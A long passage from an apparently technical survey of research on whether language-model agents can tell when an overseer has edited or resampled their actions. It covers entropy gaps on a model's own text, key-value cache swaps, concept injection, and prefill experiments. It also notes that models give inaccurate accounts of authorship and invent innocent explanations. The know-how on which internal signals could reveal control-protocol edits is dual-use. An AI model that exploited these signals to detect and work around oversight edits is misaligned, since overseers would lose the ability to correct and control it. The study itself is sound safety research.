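In the cache example, the overseer's replacement was `python -m pytest test_prices.py -v`. It has no comments, introduction or variable names, the features models seem to rely on most. When Barkhordar and Thapa stripped such features from whole functions, 26% to 33% of the pairs became identical in three of their pairings. A command of a few words leaves even less room for differences, so two models may often write the same one. Quality isn't much of a clue either, since there are few ways for one working test command to be better than another. The agent also sees only the replacement, so it has to judge a single text on its own, which is the kind of judgment models do worst at.

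An agent has some advantages over a model in these experiments. It can compare a command with the others in its history, and a sudden change of style may be easier to notice than an unfamiliar style on its own. If an editor replaces a whole script, the agent also has more text to judge. Poor results on isolated passages therefore do not show that an agent would miss an edit.

An agent could not detect resampling from writing style, even if it knew its own style perfectly, because the agent also wrote the replacement. To notice the change, it would need some trace of the original action.

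## Internal signals: surprise and stored intentions

The studies of self-recognition mostly asked models who had written a text and scored their answers. But a model also predicts every token before reading it, so it can react to text it didn't write without reporting that it noticed anything. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey found that models become less certain of what comes next when they read a reply that is not their own. They also found that a model can sometimes tell whether somebody else began its reply, apparently by comparing the reply with a topic it had chosen earlier. The loss of certainty and the ability to report seem to rely on different internal mechanisms, so an edited action could affect an agent's behaviour even if the agent can't report the edit.

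### Entropy on a model's own text

Before each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. If token $v$ has probability $p_v$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

It is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and about 0.69 nats when the model is evenly split between two.

Asvin G. and Lindsey had five chat models from different developers answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then read all five sets of answers, and the researchers measured its entropy at every token. Each model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. If one model's answers had been easier to predict, all five would have had their lowest entropy on those answers.

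The gap grew with each larger size class, from close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The difference is far bigger when Llama-3.1-70B reads web pages instead of its own chat replies. Its median entropy is 1.74 nats on the web pages and 0.02 on the replies. But the web pages also differ from the replies in subject matter, style and chat formatting, so this comparison is weaker evidence about authorship.

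The gap also depends on post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. OLMo-3, a model with 32 billion parameters, is publicly available at several stages of training. The base model had no gap on its own text. A gap appeared after training on example replies, but only for text in the assistant's turn. After further training on pairs of better and worse replies, it also appeared in the user's turn and in plain text. Reinforcement learning then widened it. It is surprising that the first two post-training stages were enough to produce the gap, since neither requires a model to practise on its own output.

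Style alone does not seem to explain the result. When the researchers told all five models to write as pirates, or as scientists, each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text. Llama's entropy was lowest when it was in the ordinary assistant role and read replies it had written in that role. An agent's commands also normally appear in the assistant's turn, where Llama's gap was largest.

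Asvin G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition. Their measurement shows only that a model predicts more confidently after text it wrote. This could happen because the text is familiar, even if the model doesn't represent who wrote it.

### How surprise changes entropy

The surprise of a token is $S = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. When the model samples from its own predictions, its average surprise equals their entropy, $H$, so the excess surprise, $S - H$, averages zero. The excess is usually higher on text by an author with different habits, but it would average below zero if that author always wrote the model's most probable token.

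To find out what a single token does, Asvin G. and Lindsey took a fixed text, recorded the model's entropy $H$, added one token and recorded the new entropy $H'$. They repeated this with tokens that ranged from the model's first choice to unlikely ones. The results roughly followed a straight line:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta.$$

Here $a$ is how strongly the model reacts to excess surprise, and $\beta$ is the change when a token is exactly as surprising as expected. The value of $a$ was similar in a chat model starting a reply, the same model reading web text, and a base model reading web text. The value of $\beta$ was near zero on web text but strongly negative at the start of a chat reply.

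In an invented example, $a$ is 0.1, $\beta$ is −0.2 in chat and 0 elsewhere, and the entropy is 1 nat. A token with a probability of 37% has a surprise of 1 nat, exactly as expected. The entropy then falls to 0.8 in chat and stays at 1 on web text. A token with a probability of 5% has a surprise of 3 nats, which leaves the entropy at 1 in chat and raises it to 1.2 on web text. So in chat, an expected token makes the model more certain, but one this surprising does not. The real value of $\beta$ may differ later in a reply, because all the chat measurements come from the first token, which may reduce uncertainty more than later tokens do.

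The line shows a correlation, and the researchers also tested for cause. They grouped the model's internal states by how surprising the latest token had been and averaged the states in each group. Then they pushed the model's state towards one of these averages while keeping the text the same. Pushing towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing towards low surprise reduced it.

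The same method had little effect when applied to the model's representation of entropy. Entropy could also be read from the model's states, but shifting the represented value across a range of 0.93 nats changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. The model's representation of surprise therefore affects how certain it is, while its representation of entropy seems to be little more than a by-product. Asvin G. and Lindsey don't know how surprise has this effect, or what else contributes to the gap between the model's own text and foreign text.

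One of their comparisons resembles an edited history. The same chat model read two sets of conversations in the same format, but a small Qwen model had written the assistant's turns in one set. The internal direction that tracked surprise in one set was nearly at right angles to the direction that tracked it in the other, and the same was true of entropy, so replacing the earlier turns had changed how the model represented both quantities. But the researchers replaced every assistant turn with text from a much smaller model, and replacing one command among many genuine ones may have no such effect.

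For resampled actions, surprise is informative in the same cases as the likelihood ratio. In the cache example, all the acceptable commands together had a probability of 5%, so any one of them in the agent's history has a surprise of at least 3 nats, while a choice between 95% and 5% has an entropy of only 0.2 nats. But the agent's own sampling would produce the same signal one time in twenty. The reaction may also be brief, so *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) measures surprise and entropy over just the eight tokens after a swapped word.

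### A topic chosen before the first word

Surprise depends on a model's expectations, which can extend well beyond the next token. Asvin G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of requests. One request in each pair left the topic open, such as asking the model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and the other named a topic, such as haggis. They sampled 50 replies to each open request from the chat model Llama-3.1-70B and 50 from its base model. In all eight subjects, the chat model chose the same few topics far more often than the base model did. Its choice of topic was therefore largely fixed before it began to reply.

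The researchers then interfered with that choice. They took the chat model's own opening words from its reply to the haggis request, "Haggis is", and placed them at the start of its reply to the open one. The model continued from there, and they measured its entropy from the sixth token to the 300th. In every subject, entropy was higher than when the same words followed the request that had named haggis. (One sentence in the paper states this comparison the wrong way round, but its figure and its conclusions agree.)

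A simpler explanation is that an open request leaves more to decide, even after the first words have fixed the topic. But the base model's entropy was *lower* after the open request, which is evidence against this explanation. The two models differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison is not conclusive.

In this experiment, the foreign text was the model's own, written in response to a different request. This matches evidence in *Thought Branches* that a model's own text can be out of place if it comes from another run. An overseer could cause the same sort of conflict by reusing an action the agent had taken elsewhere.

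### The key-value cache

A model can hold a plan that it has not written down, because it reuses what it computed for earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the keys of the earlier ones to determine how much of each value to mix in. A token's key and value depend only on the text up to that token, so they stay the same as the text grows, and the software stores them in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. If the model already leaned towards a certain food while it read the user's request, the keys and values for the request can encode that leaning, and every later token can draw on it.

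This stored intention depends only on the text before an action, so it does not record what the model did, and replacing the action leaves it unchanged. If the agent was undecided between rerunning a test and opening a file, both actions fit the stored intention equally well.

### Swapping the intention

Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether a model uses such an intention when it reports on its own replies. Llama-3.1-70B answered one of the paired requests and then, under the instructions that mention a 50% chance, judged whether researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The researchers replaced the keys and values for the user's request with those from the other request in the pair, without changing the text.

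They first let the model answer an open request freely, and it correctly reported that nobody had written its opening for it. Then they swapped in the keys and values of the request about haggis (or its equivalent in the other subjects). The stored intention no longer matched the topic the model had chosen, and the model now reported a prefill that did not exist. In each of the eight subjects, the swap worked for at least one of the moments they tried. At the first token of the reply, it worked in five.

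The reverse swap hid real prefills from the model. The researchers tested it on the five subjects in which a short prefill of 4 to 15 tokens reliably led to a "prefilled" verdict. Before the swap, the probability of that verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99. After they made the stored intention match the planted topic, it fell to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four. In the remaining three subjects, the model did not reliably notice a short prefill, even though its instructions told it to look for one.

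### Two routes

Surprise could also explain the verdicts, if the model had simply stored a record that the start of its reply was unexpected. The timing of the swap is evidence against this. The swap still reversed the verdict when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just before it began to judge. A swap that late could not change any surprise the model had registered while processing the answer, so the model must have compared the answer with the stored intention only when it produced the verdict.

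Asvin G. and Lindsey also split the effect of the swap into a part along the surprise and entropy directions they had found earlier and a part containing everything else. The first part alone did not change the verdict, while the second alone reproduced the full reversal. Surprise therefore affects the model's certainty while it reads, but the explicit verdict comes from a separate comparison the model makes on demand. The test covers only the directions they had identified, and the model may also represent surprise in other ways.

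The separation would explain why, when Ackerman and Panickssery asked their small Llama model about authorship, its answers were almost unrelated to how predictable the text was to the model. An overseer who asks an agent whether it wrote an action may therefore learn little about how that action has affected the agent.

### Making a planted word seem intended

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a different method, concept injection, to change the intentions of Claude models. Concept injection adds a pattern of activity to a model's internal state without changing the text. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's state after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average state after the same request about other words.

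Lindsey asked models to read a sentence and reply with the first word that came to mind, but filled in the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", models usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations while it read the sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it.

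In one control, injecting the pattern for a different word did not have the same effect, so the effect did not come from the disturbance alone. In another, injecting the right pattern after the planted word, during the follow-up question, did not work either, so the model must have used its state from before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and several other Claude models showed it more weakly.

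This agrees with the cache experiment, which used different models and a different intervention. In both cases, changing what the model had been about to say changed whether it accepted the text in its turn. Lindsey points out that a model could make this judgment by looking up a stored prediction, by working out afresh what it would have said, or by something in between. In an agent, looking up the prediction and working it out afresh would lead to the same comparison, since both start from the same earlier text.

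A model can also disown a reply for reasons unrelated to its intentions. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked ten open models Lindsey's question about harmful replies whose openings had been written for them. The models claimed 25.3% of the replies as intended and disowned the rest largely through the mechanisms that make them refuse harmful requests.

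### The dispute over introspective access

These results suggest that models can consult their own internal states, but researchers disagree about how far. Most of the argument concerns another of Lindsey's experiments, in which researchers tell the model that they may inject a "thought" and ask whether it detects one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. The standard Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

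One objection is that an injection might simply make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found this in Llama-3.1-8B. With a strong injection in the earliest layer, the model seemed to detect injections with 97% accuracy, but the same injections pushed it just as far towards "yes" when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across all settings, the two shifts were correlated at 0.999. Lindsey had run a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no such shift, so the problem may be specific to smaller models.

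The Llama model did better on questions where a bias towards answering "yes" would not help. Hahami and colleagues injected a pattern into one of ten sentences and asked which one. At the best setting, the model was right 88% of the time (chance is 10%). It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection up to 83% of the time (chance is 50%). Both abilities disappeared when the injection came in later layers. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that this kind of ability appears in models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and generally improves with size.

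In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected up to 54% of injections and Llama up to 32%, depending on the layer, with no false alarms. They were much worse at identifying the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The models seem to detect that something is odd without being able to identify it.

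Lederman and Mahowald also asked the models whether *another* model had received an injection, which the models had no evidence to answer. A model that had itself been injected with a pattern often said "yes" to this question too. At some layers it said "yes" much more often about itself, and an earlier version of the paper interpreted this as a sign of direct access to its own state. Lederman and Mahowald later lost confidence in that interpretation. They had used a longer prompt for the question about another model, and when they made the prompt about the model itself equally long, it said "yes" less often to that question too. When both prompts were short, the model still said "yes" more often about itself at some settings.

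The models may also be detecting only that something about the situation is unusual, rather than a change to their internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials without any injection, in which a strange prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported injections in these trials too. When given "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell manipulated text from an injection.

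Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the other side in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. They kept the text identical, injected a pattern at one of ten positions or at none, and scored only the first token of the answer so the model could not pick up clues from its own reply. Three small open models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. These figures are on the high side because the researchers had selected the concepts that each model located best. They also found that one group of components affects whether the model reports a change and another affects which position it names. Resetting the first group suppressed reports even when the second still held information about the position.

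A model can therefore hold information about a change without reporting it. Similarly, Lederman and Mahowald found that on trials where their models denied detecting anything, the middle layers had often leaned strongly towards "yes" before the last layers reversed it.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access to internal states mixed. Besides Lindsey's work and Song and colleagues' negative results on grammar, it cites an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour. The model predicted that behaviour better than a second model trained on records of it.

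This dispute matters less than it might seem for an agent with an edited history. An edit changes text the agent can read, whereas an injection changes only the model's state. The agent needs no privileged access to find a command odd, and a general sense that something is unusual might be enough. But a strange tool result or an unlucky sample of the agent's own would produce the same sense, and the agent could not tell from it which of its actions had changed. An odd word in a model's own turn does not always produce this sense either. In one variant, Lederman and Mahowald made each model reply "Bread." instead of "Ok." to the explanation of the experiment. When there was no injection, neither model ever claimed to detect one.

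### From short answers to agents' histories

Most of the detailed experiments in *From Simulation to Enaction* used one model, Llama-3.1-70B. The other models it compared are of similar age and much less capable than the best current models. The prompts were general-knowledge questions and requests to pick a topic. Lindsey's planted words were unrelated to the sentences before them, which makes them far more conspicuous than a sensible test command that replaces another sensible one.

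None of these experiments tested a model on an agent's task. Asvin G. and Lindsey note that an agent's history mixes the agent's own writing with large amounts of text from other sources, such as files and tool results, and that they don't know how the entropy effect behaves in such a mixture. The gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats is an average over whole answers. A replaced command may be 20 tokens long and followed by hundreds of tokens of test output, and any extra uncertainty could disappear before the agent chooses its next action.

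If the effect persists, it would matter most for edited actions. An agent would choose its next step slightly more randomly after a command it didn't write than after one of its own, whether or not it could report the difference. Resampling would mostly avoid this because the replacement comes from the agent's own predictions.

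## What models answer when asked whether a message is theirs

A model can hold information about a planted message without reporting it, so an overseer who asks may get an incomplete answer. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues planted text in models' replies to questions of taste, then asked the models whether they had written everything themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing between 9% and 35% of the planted texts that contradicted its preferences, depending on where the text was, and never denied writing its own replies. When the researchers changed the question, it denied writing about 95% of one kind of planted text. It also often returned to its usual preference while still claiming it had written the planted text.

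### The preference experiment

Wang and colleagues used inconsequential questions, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters, so that objections to harmful content would not be mistaken for recognition. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. Each model answered seven paraphrases of every question, and the researchers kept a question for that model only if it chose the same option all seven times.

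Eight models had enough stable preferences for the experiment. The number of questions ranged from 346 for DeepSeek V3 to 673 for Gemini 3 Flash, with 652 for Opus 4.5. Because each model was asked its own set of questions, small differences between models mean little.

The researchers planted text in one of three places:

- In the reasoning. The model's turn opened with a few sentences of deliberation that leaned towards one option and stopped mid-sentence.
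- In the answer. The turn opened with about 25 words of an answer, also cut off mid-sentence.
- In an earlier reply. The conversation already contained a complete answer in the model's name, and the user then asked for one final choice.

The earlier reply is closest to what an agent finds after an overseer replaces one of its actions. Half of the planted texts argued for the option the model preferred, and half for the other. In the main experiment, the tested model had written these texts itself after being told to argue for a given option. They were foreign only in that the model would not have written them in that conversation.

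To measure detection, the researchers let the model continue from the planted text, then asked whether any of its earlier content had been inserted. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately, without reasoning. The researchers also asked about unaltered replies, to count false alarms. To measure resistance, they had GPT-5 judge whether the model's final choice departed from the one in the planted text.

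In two of the paper's examples, Opus gave different answers when asked whether it had written the earlier text. In one, Opus preferred origami to knitting a scarf, and the researchers gave it reasoning that leaned towards the scarf. It finished the planted sentence but chose origami, and later answered "not me". In the other, an earlier reply in its name praised manicured lawns. Opus switched to its real preference, a wildflower garden, and explained that its first answer had leaned towards "what's conventionally valued". It later said it had written everything.

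### How often Opus noticed

The table gives the results for text that opposed Opus's preference.

| Place of the planted text | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus raised no false alarms in any of the three conditions, and its balanced accuracy was between 55% and 68%. It did worst on the earlier reply, the condition that matters most for agents.

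Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model from the same family, detected far more, catching 89% of planted reasoning and 66% of planted answers. Its false alarm rate was at most 4% in any condition. Gemini 3 Flash also did better than chance, though it wrongly answered "not me" for 7.9% of its own replies in the reasoning condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never answered "not me", whatever the researchers had planted.

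Even Opus's alarms may be unreliable in ordinary use, although it raised no false ones in testing. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% could easily produce none in a few hundred replies, but it would make most alarms false if only 1% of messages were planted.

### How the question changes the answer

The standard question mentions prefill attacks by name. Wang and colleagues tried three other versions on Opus. One asked Opus whether it had written every word of its previous turns. Another kept the standard wording but let Opus reason before it answered. The most detailed version explained how someone can insert text into a model's turn and listed signs to look for, such as an unfamiliar voice or a conclusion the model wouldn't reach.

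Detection was lower with the plain question than with the standard one in every condition, so some of Opus's detections depended on the researchers having raised the possibility. Detection was higher when Opus could reason or was asked the detailed question. For planted reasoning that opposed its preference, balanced accuracy rose from 72% with the standard question to 96% when it could reason and 86% with the detailed question. (The paper's main results give 67.6% for the standard question.) For an earlier reply, accuracy rose from near chance to about 70% with either change.

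An immediate answer of "me" is therefore weak evidence of what Opus could work out. When it reasons, it can reread the conversation and compare its parts, which may be how it found most of what it had missed. Answers to the detailed question are harder to interpret because the question lists signs of a planted message, and an agent in ordinary use wouldn't have that list.

The researchers also tried warning Opus at the start of the conversation that some of its content might not be its own. Detection rose by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But the warning also made Opus depart from its own previous answer more often in unaltered conversations, from 1% to 12% of them in the earlier-reply condition. So an overseer who warns an agent about edits would also change how it treats its real history.

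### Why detection and resistance come apart

Across all models and conditions, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08). To find out what drives each, Wang and colleagues had four other models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2, rewrite the planted texts in their own styles while keeping the arguments. This let them separate the effect of a foreign style from the effect of an opposing view.

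They report these effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. An odds ratio is the factor by which a change multiplies those odds, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. An odds ratio of 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 10% to about 34%, and one of 32 would raise a resistance rate of 3% to about 50%.

| Model | Foreign style, on detection | Opposing view, on detection | Foreign style, on resistance | Opposing view, on resistance |
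|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

A foreign style affected the Claude models' detection of planted text much more than an opposing view did, and the effect of an opposing view on Haiku's detection could be due to chance. For Gemini 3 Flash, an opposing view affected detection more, and a foreign style made no difference. In all eight models, resistance depended mainly on the opposing view. The largest increase in resistance from a foreign style, 1.6 for Opus, nearly disappeared in a second analysis that allowed for differences between questions.

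Opposing views have a large effect on resistance partly because of how resistance is measured. To "resist" a text that argues for the model's own favourite option, the model would have to give up a preference it had stated seven times out of seven. The small effect of style is more informative. If models resisted because they recognised the text as foreign, they should have resisted more when another model had rewritten it, but they mostly did not.

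The researchers also planted opposing texts on questions that Opus had answered less consistently. Opus resisted more on the questions it had answered more consistently, but its detection rate hardly changed. Resistance in this experiment seems to come from the strength of the preference, and a model can act on a preference without checking where the preceding text came from.

Opus's wording fits this explanation. In 63% of the 596 continuations where it resisted, it reversed itself with a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection", as people do when they change their minds. In 40%, it gave its preferred answer without acknowledging the planted one. (The categories overlap.) In about 27%, it mentioned the earlier text directly, but in many of these, like the one about the garden, it treated that text as a first answer that it had since improved on.

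### The clues Opus gave

Wang and colleagues collected 2,322 explanations in which Opus concluded that someone had tampered with its output. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort the explanations by the clues mentioned, and an explanation could mention several.

| Clue | Reasoning | Answer | Earlier reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual format or structure | 97% | 21% | 3% |
| Style unlike Opus's own | 25% | 77% | 69% |
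| Experiences or tastes Opus says it lacks | 8% | 57% | 44% |
| Contradiction between parts of the output | 16% | 12% | 50% |

The 97% detection rate for planted reasoning comes from a limitation of the experiment. Developers of closed models such as Opus don't let outsiders write in the model's private reasoning, so the researchers put the planted reasoning in the visible reply, after a tag that marks the start of a thinking block. Opus rarely writes such a tag when it answers a casual question, and it said so. Many of its detections may therefore be weak evidence that it would notice when an overseer edits reasoning in its normal place.

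The tag can't be the whole explanation. All the planted reasoning contained it, but under the standard question Opus detected only about a third of that reasoning, and only 6% when the planted text imitated Opus's own answers. The two unaltered replies that the paper prints for this condition also contain the tag, and Opus never disowned an unaltered reply under the standard question. Opus may have pointed to the tag because it was easy to name, even though something else had led it to disown the text.

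Other explanations are also somewhat suspect. Opus disowned a planted answer about chewy gummies, saying "I don't actually have taste experiences or genuine snack preferences". But one of its unaltered replies recommended a ceramic mug partly for how it feels in your hands. A model that judges authorship by what it believes about itself will sometimes be wrong about what it writes.

In the earlier-reply condition, half the explanations mentioned a contradiction, usually between the planted reply and the final choice. Opus had often created that contradiction by going back to its own preference. Resisting a planted reply can therefore give Opus evidence that the reply was planted, even though it rarely both resists and detects the plant when it has to answer at once. An agent that changes its mind for an ordinary reason would leave the same kind of contradiction in its history.

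### Pirates and capital letters

Four of the eight models almost never answered "not me" in the main experiment. Either they could not recognise the planted texts or the texts were too similar to their own. To find out which, Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite the texts in three absurd styles: pirate dialect, capital letters with many exclamation marks, and "uwu" (cute internet baby talk). The table shows how often each model answered "not me".

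| Model | Pirate | Capitals | Uwu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.7% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.2% | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.7% | 19.5% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 55.5% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4% | 3.6% | 42.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 1.0% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3-coder | 0.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% |

The researchers conclude that the weaker models can detect planted text if its style is different enough. This is convincing for Gemma, which disowned nearly all of the baby talk. It is less convincing for Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, which claimed practically every pirate speech as their own. It is hard to believe that they found nothing unusual in the style, and they may answer "me" almost regardless of the text. A strange style could also lead a model to treat the conversation as role play, where a pirate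 speech might seem like something it would have written. For a similar reason, Wang and colleagues warn against comparing these rates directly with the main results.

### Higher stakes

Researchers usually plant text to study dangerous behaviour, which models react to much more strongly than to gardens and games. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 331 items on more serious subjects. Some asked whether the model would say, for example, that increasing its own power was its highest priority. Others asked for moral judgments about everyday actions.

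With planted reasoning, Opus's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 30% to 66%. Detection did not improve, and Opus's balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 53%, close to guessing.

Of 493 continuations in which Opus had resisted, essentially none disowned the planted text. One trial included an earlier reply, in Opus's name, that it was wrong to wake a niece for school because children need sleep. Opus reversed the verdict, calling its first response "overthinking it to an absurd degree". In other trials, it blamed the question and suspected that the wording was meant to make it admit to something.

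This is the study's clearest evidence that a model's resistance to a message does not show that it recognizes the message as someone else's. It is also somewhat reassuring for safety tests that plant a misdeed, because the model's objection to the content, which such tests are meant to measure, can explain most of the resistance.

### Harmful replies and the word "tampering"

Also in June 2026, Nguyen and colleagues studied harmful replies from ten open models, having supplied the opening of each reply themselves. They asked each model Lindsey's question, whether it had meant to say that, and separately asked whether anyone had tampered with its response.

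On average, the models claimed 25.3% of planted replies as intended, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they claim ordinary ones. Where the planted opening had changed whether the model complied, Qwen3-14B claimed 13% of the planted replies and 87% of its ordinary ones. Llama-3.2-3B claimed only 7% of planted replies, but also only 15% of its ordinary ones. Gemma-3-4B claimed planted replies more often than ordinary ones, 77% against 68%.

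Models that disowned a reply rarely blamed someone else for it. About half of the Llama models' rejections cited their rules or policies, and about half of the Gemma models' rejections described the reply as a failure of their own safety protocols. A model that apologises for its own malfunction has accepted that it wrote the text, which explains why asking about tampering produced such different answers from asking whether the model meant the reply. Across all 1,085 requests, Qwen3-14B said that it had not meant 58% of the planted replies, but it denied tampering in 99.9% of cases. It also denied tampering for all of its ordinary replies, so its answers gave almost no information about whether tampering had happened. Only two of the ten models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, reported tampering noticeably more often when it had happened.

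To check whether the models were reacting only to harmful content, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the harmful openings with harmless ones of the same length. They took these from the model's own answers to unrelated questions, such as one about photosynthesis, so the openings did not fit the request. Qwen3-14B claimed 84% of the resulting replies as intended, the same share as for its ordinary replies. For the Qwen models, the apparent recognition was therefore a reaction to harm. The two larger Gemma models disowned the harmless openings more often than the harmful ones. But a passage about photosynthesis in reply to an unrelated request looks like a mistake whoever wrote it, so this doesn't show that the models recognised the passage as inserted.

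Training can improve the answers, but only narrowly. Nguyen and colleagues trained nine of the models to claim their ordinary replies as their own and deny writing the planted ones. The gap between the two claim rates grew in all six models with at least 8 billion parameters, mostly because they claimed more of their ordinary replies. The improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering, and after the training most models went along with harmful planted openings more often. Training on one question may therefore not be enough to make a model report edits reliably.

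### Misreading an accurate history

A model can also be wrong about who wrote something when nobody has changed anything. In July 2026, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*) tested this on six older open models, using a task psychologists use on people. The model either received a pair of words and copied the second, or received only the first word and made up the second. It then had to say whether the second word was its own.

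When asked immediately, the models identified their own words every time. When they worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering questions about all of them, they recognised only 48% of their own words and 66% of the supplied ones, a balanced accuracy of 57%, even though the conversation still contained an accurate record of where every word had come from. Without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs.

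These were single words, which carry almost no style, and the models are weaker than current ones. But the result gives a reason to distrust a model's denial that it took an old step in a long history, because it may have lost track of a step it did take.

The model's history also labels each message as coming from the user, the system or the assistant. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (October 2026) measured how much models rely on these labels. They wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions, showed each one to 25 open models under each of the three labels without changing the wording, and asked the models who had written it.

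Only seven models claimed messages labelled as their own noticeably more often than messages with other labels. Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, gave a 77% probability that it had written a message under its own label, and at most 7% for messages under other labels, though it had written none of them. Li and colleagues count this as recognition, because they were testing whether a model knows which role in the conversation is its own. But a model that relies on the label will also wrongly claim a replacement message edited into its history, because the replacement appears under its own label.

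The researchers found an internal marker that distinguishes the model's own messages from others in 13 of the 25 models, including all seven that recognised their own messages. When they overwrote a few components of the marker in six of those seven, the models almost stopped saying that the messages were theirs. Eight of the models without the marker could reason before they answered, and these claimed at most 8% of the messages under their own label. If an overseer asked one of these eight about a replaced action, it would probably say that the action was somebody else's, but it would probably say the same about any other action.

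Formatting can also change the answer. Qwen's software normally puts an empty reasoning block before each of the model's messages, but has an option to omit the block from earlier ones. When Li and colleagues used that option, the probability that Qwen3.8-27B would claim its message fell from 79% to 10%. Letting the model reason first raised it back to 63%. Software that reformats an agent's history could therefore make the agent deny that earlier steps were its own, even when their wording is unchanged.

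### Newer Claude models

The Claude models in the preference experiment are now several versions old. *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues, March 2026) described the ability as shallow and inconsistent across models, with recent Claude models as an exception. In April, the UK AI Security Institute measured the ability in four newer Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview and a preview of Opus 4.7. That work used agents' transcripts, which contain different clues.

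Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a June 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, describes it as slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6. Susceptibility measures how far planted text can steer a model, so this finding is more about resistance than detection. Sonnet 5 could be easier to steer than Sonnet 4.6 and still be just as good at saying, when asked, that the text was not its own.

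## What models do when nobody asks

Asking a model whether it wrote a message suggests that it may not have. In ordinary use, nobody asks, and models almost never mention tampering, even with messages they would rate as suspicious if asked. Text they didn't write can still make their predictions less certain, and they sometimes correct it or call it odd. When they try to explain it, they usually invent an innocent cause.

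### One replaced message in a conversation

Wang and colleagues tested whether models flag replaced messages without being asked, using 198 conversations from two public collections. For each conversation, they made versions that kept a chosen assistant message and versions that replaced it with text from elsewhere. Fourteen models received the same 2,772 versions. In one task, the model rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the message came from a different source than the other assistant messages. In another, the model received the conversation as its own history, with an instruction to continue naturally and a final request for more help.

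Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most accurate ratings, with an AUROC of 0.80, and three other Claude models scored between 0.71 and 0.76. But when the models just continued the conversation, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering. Replacing the message made little difference to how often models carried on without questioning anything. Opus 4.6 did so 13 percentage points *more* often after a replacement, because it asked more clarifying questions in the unaltered conversations.

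To make one replacement easy to spot, the researchers swapped a passage about the software LangChain into a conversation about a Holocaust denier. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the passage a suspicion rating of 100. When told to continue the same conversation, the model responded to the user's anger and never mentioned the passage.

In a harder case, the replacement was on topic but much more formal than the short, casual messages around it. Sonnet 4 rated it 85 when asked. When Sonnet 4 continued the conversation, it adopted the formal style, with headings and bullet points. A foreign message can therefore change how a model writes afterwards, which may make the message look less out of place later.

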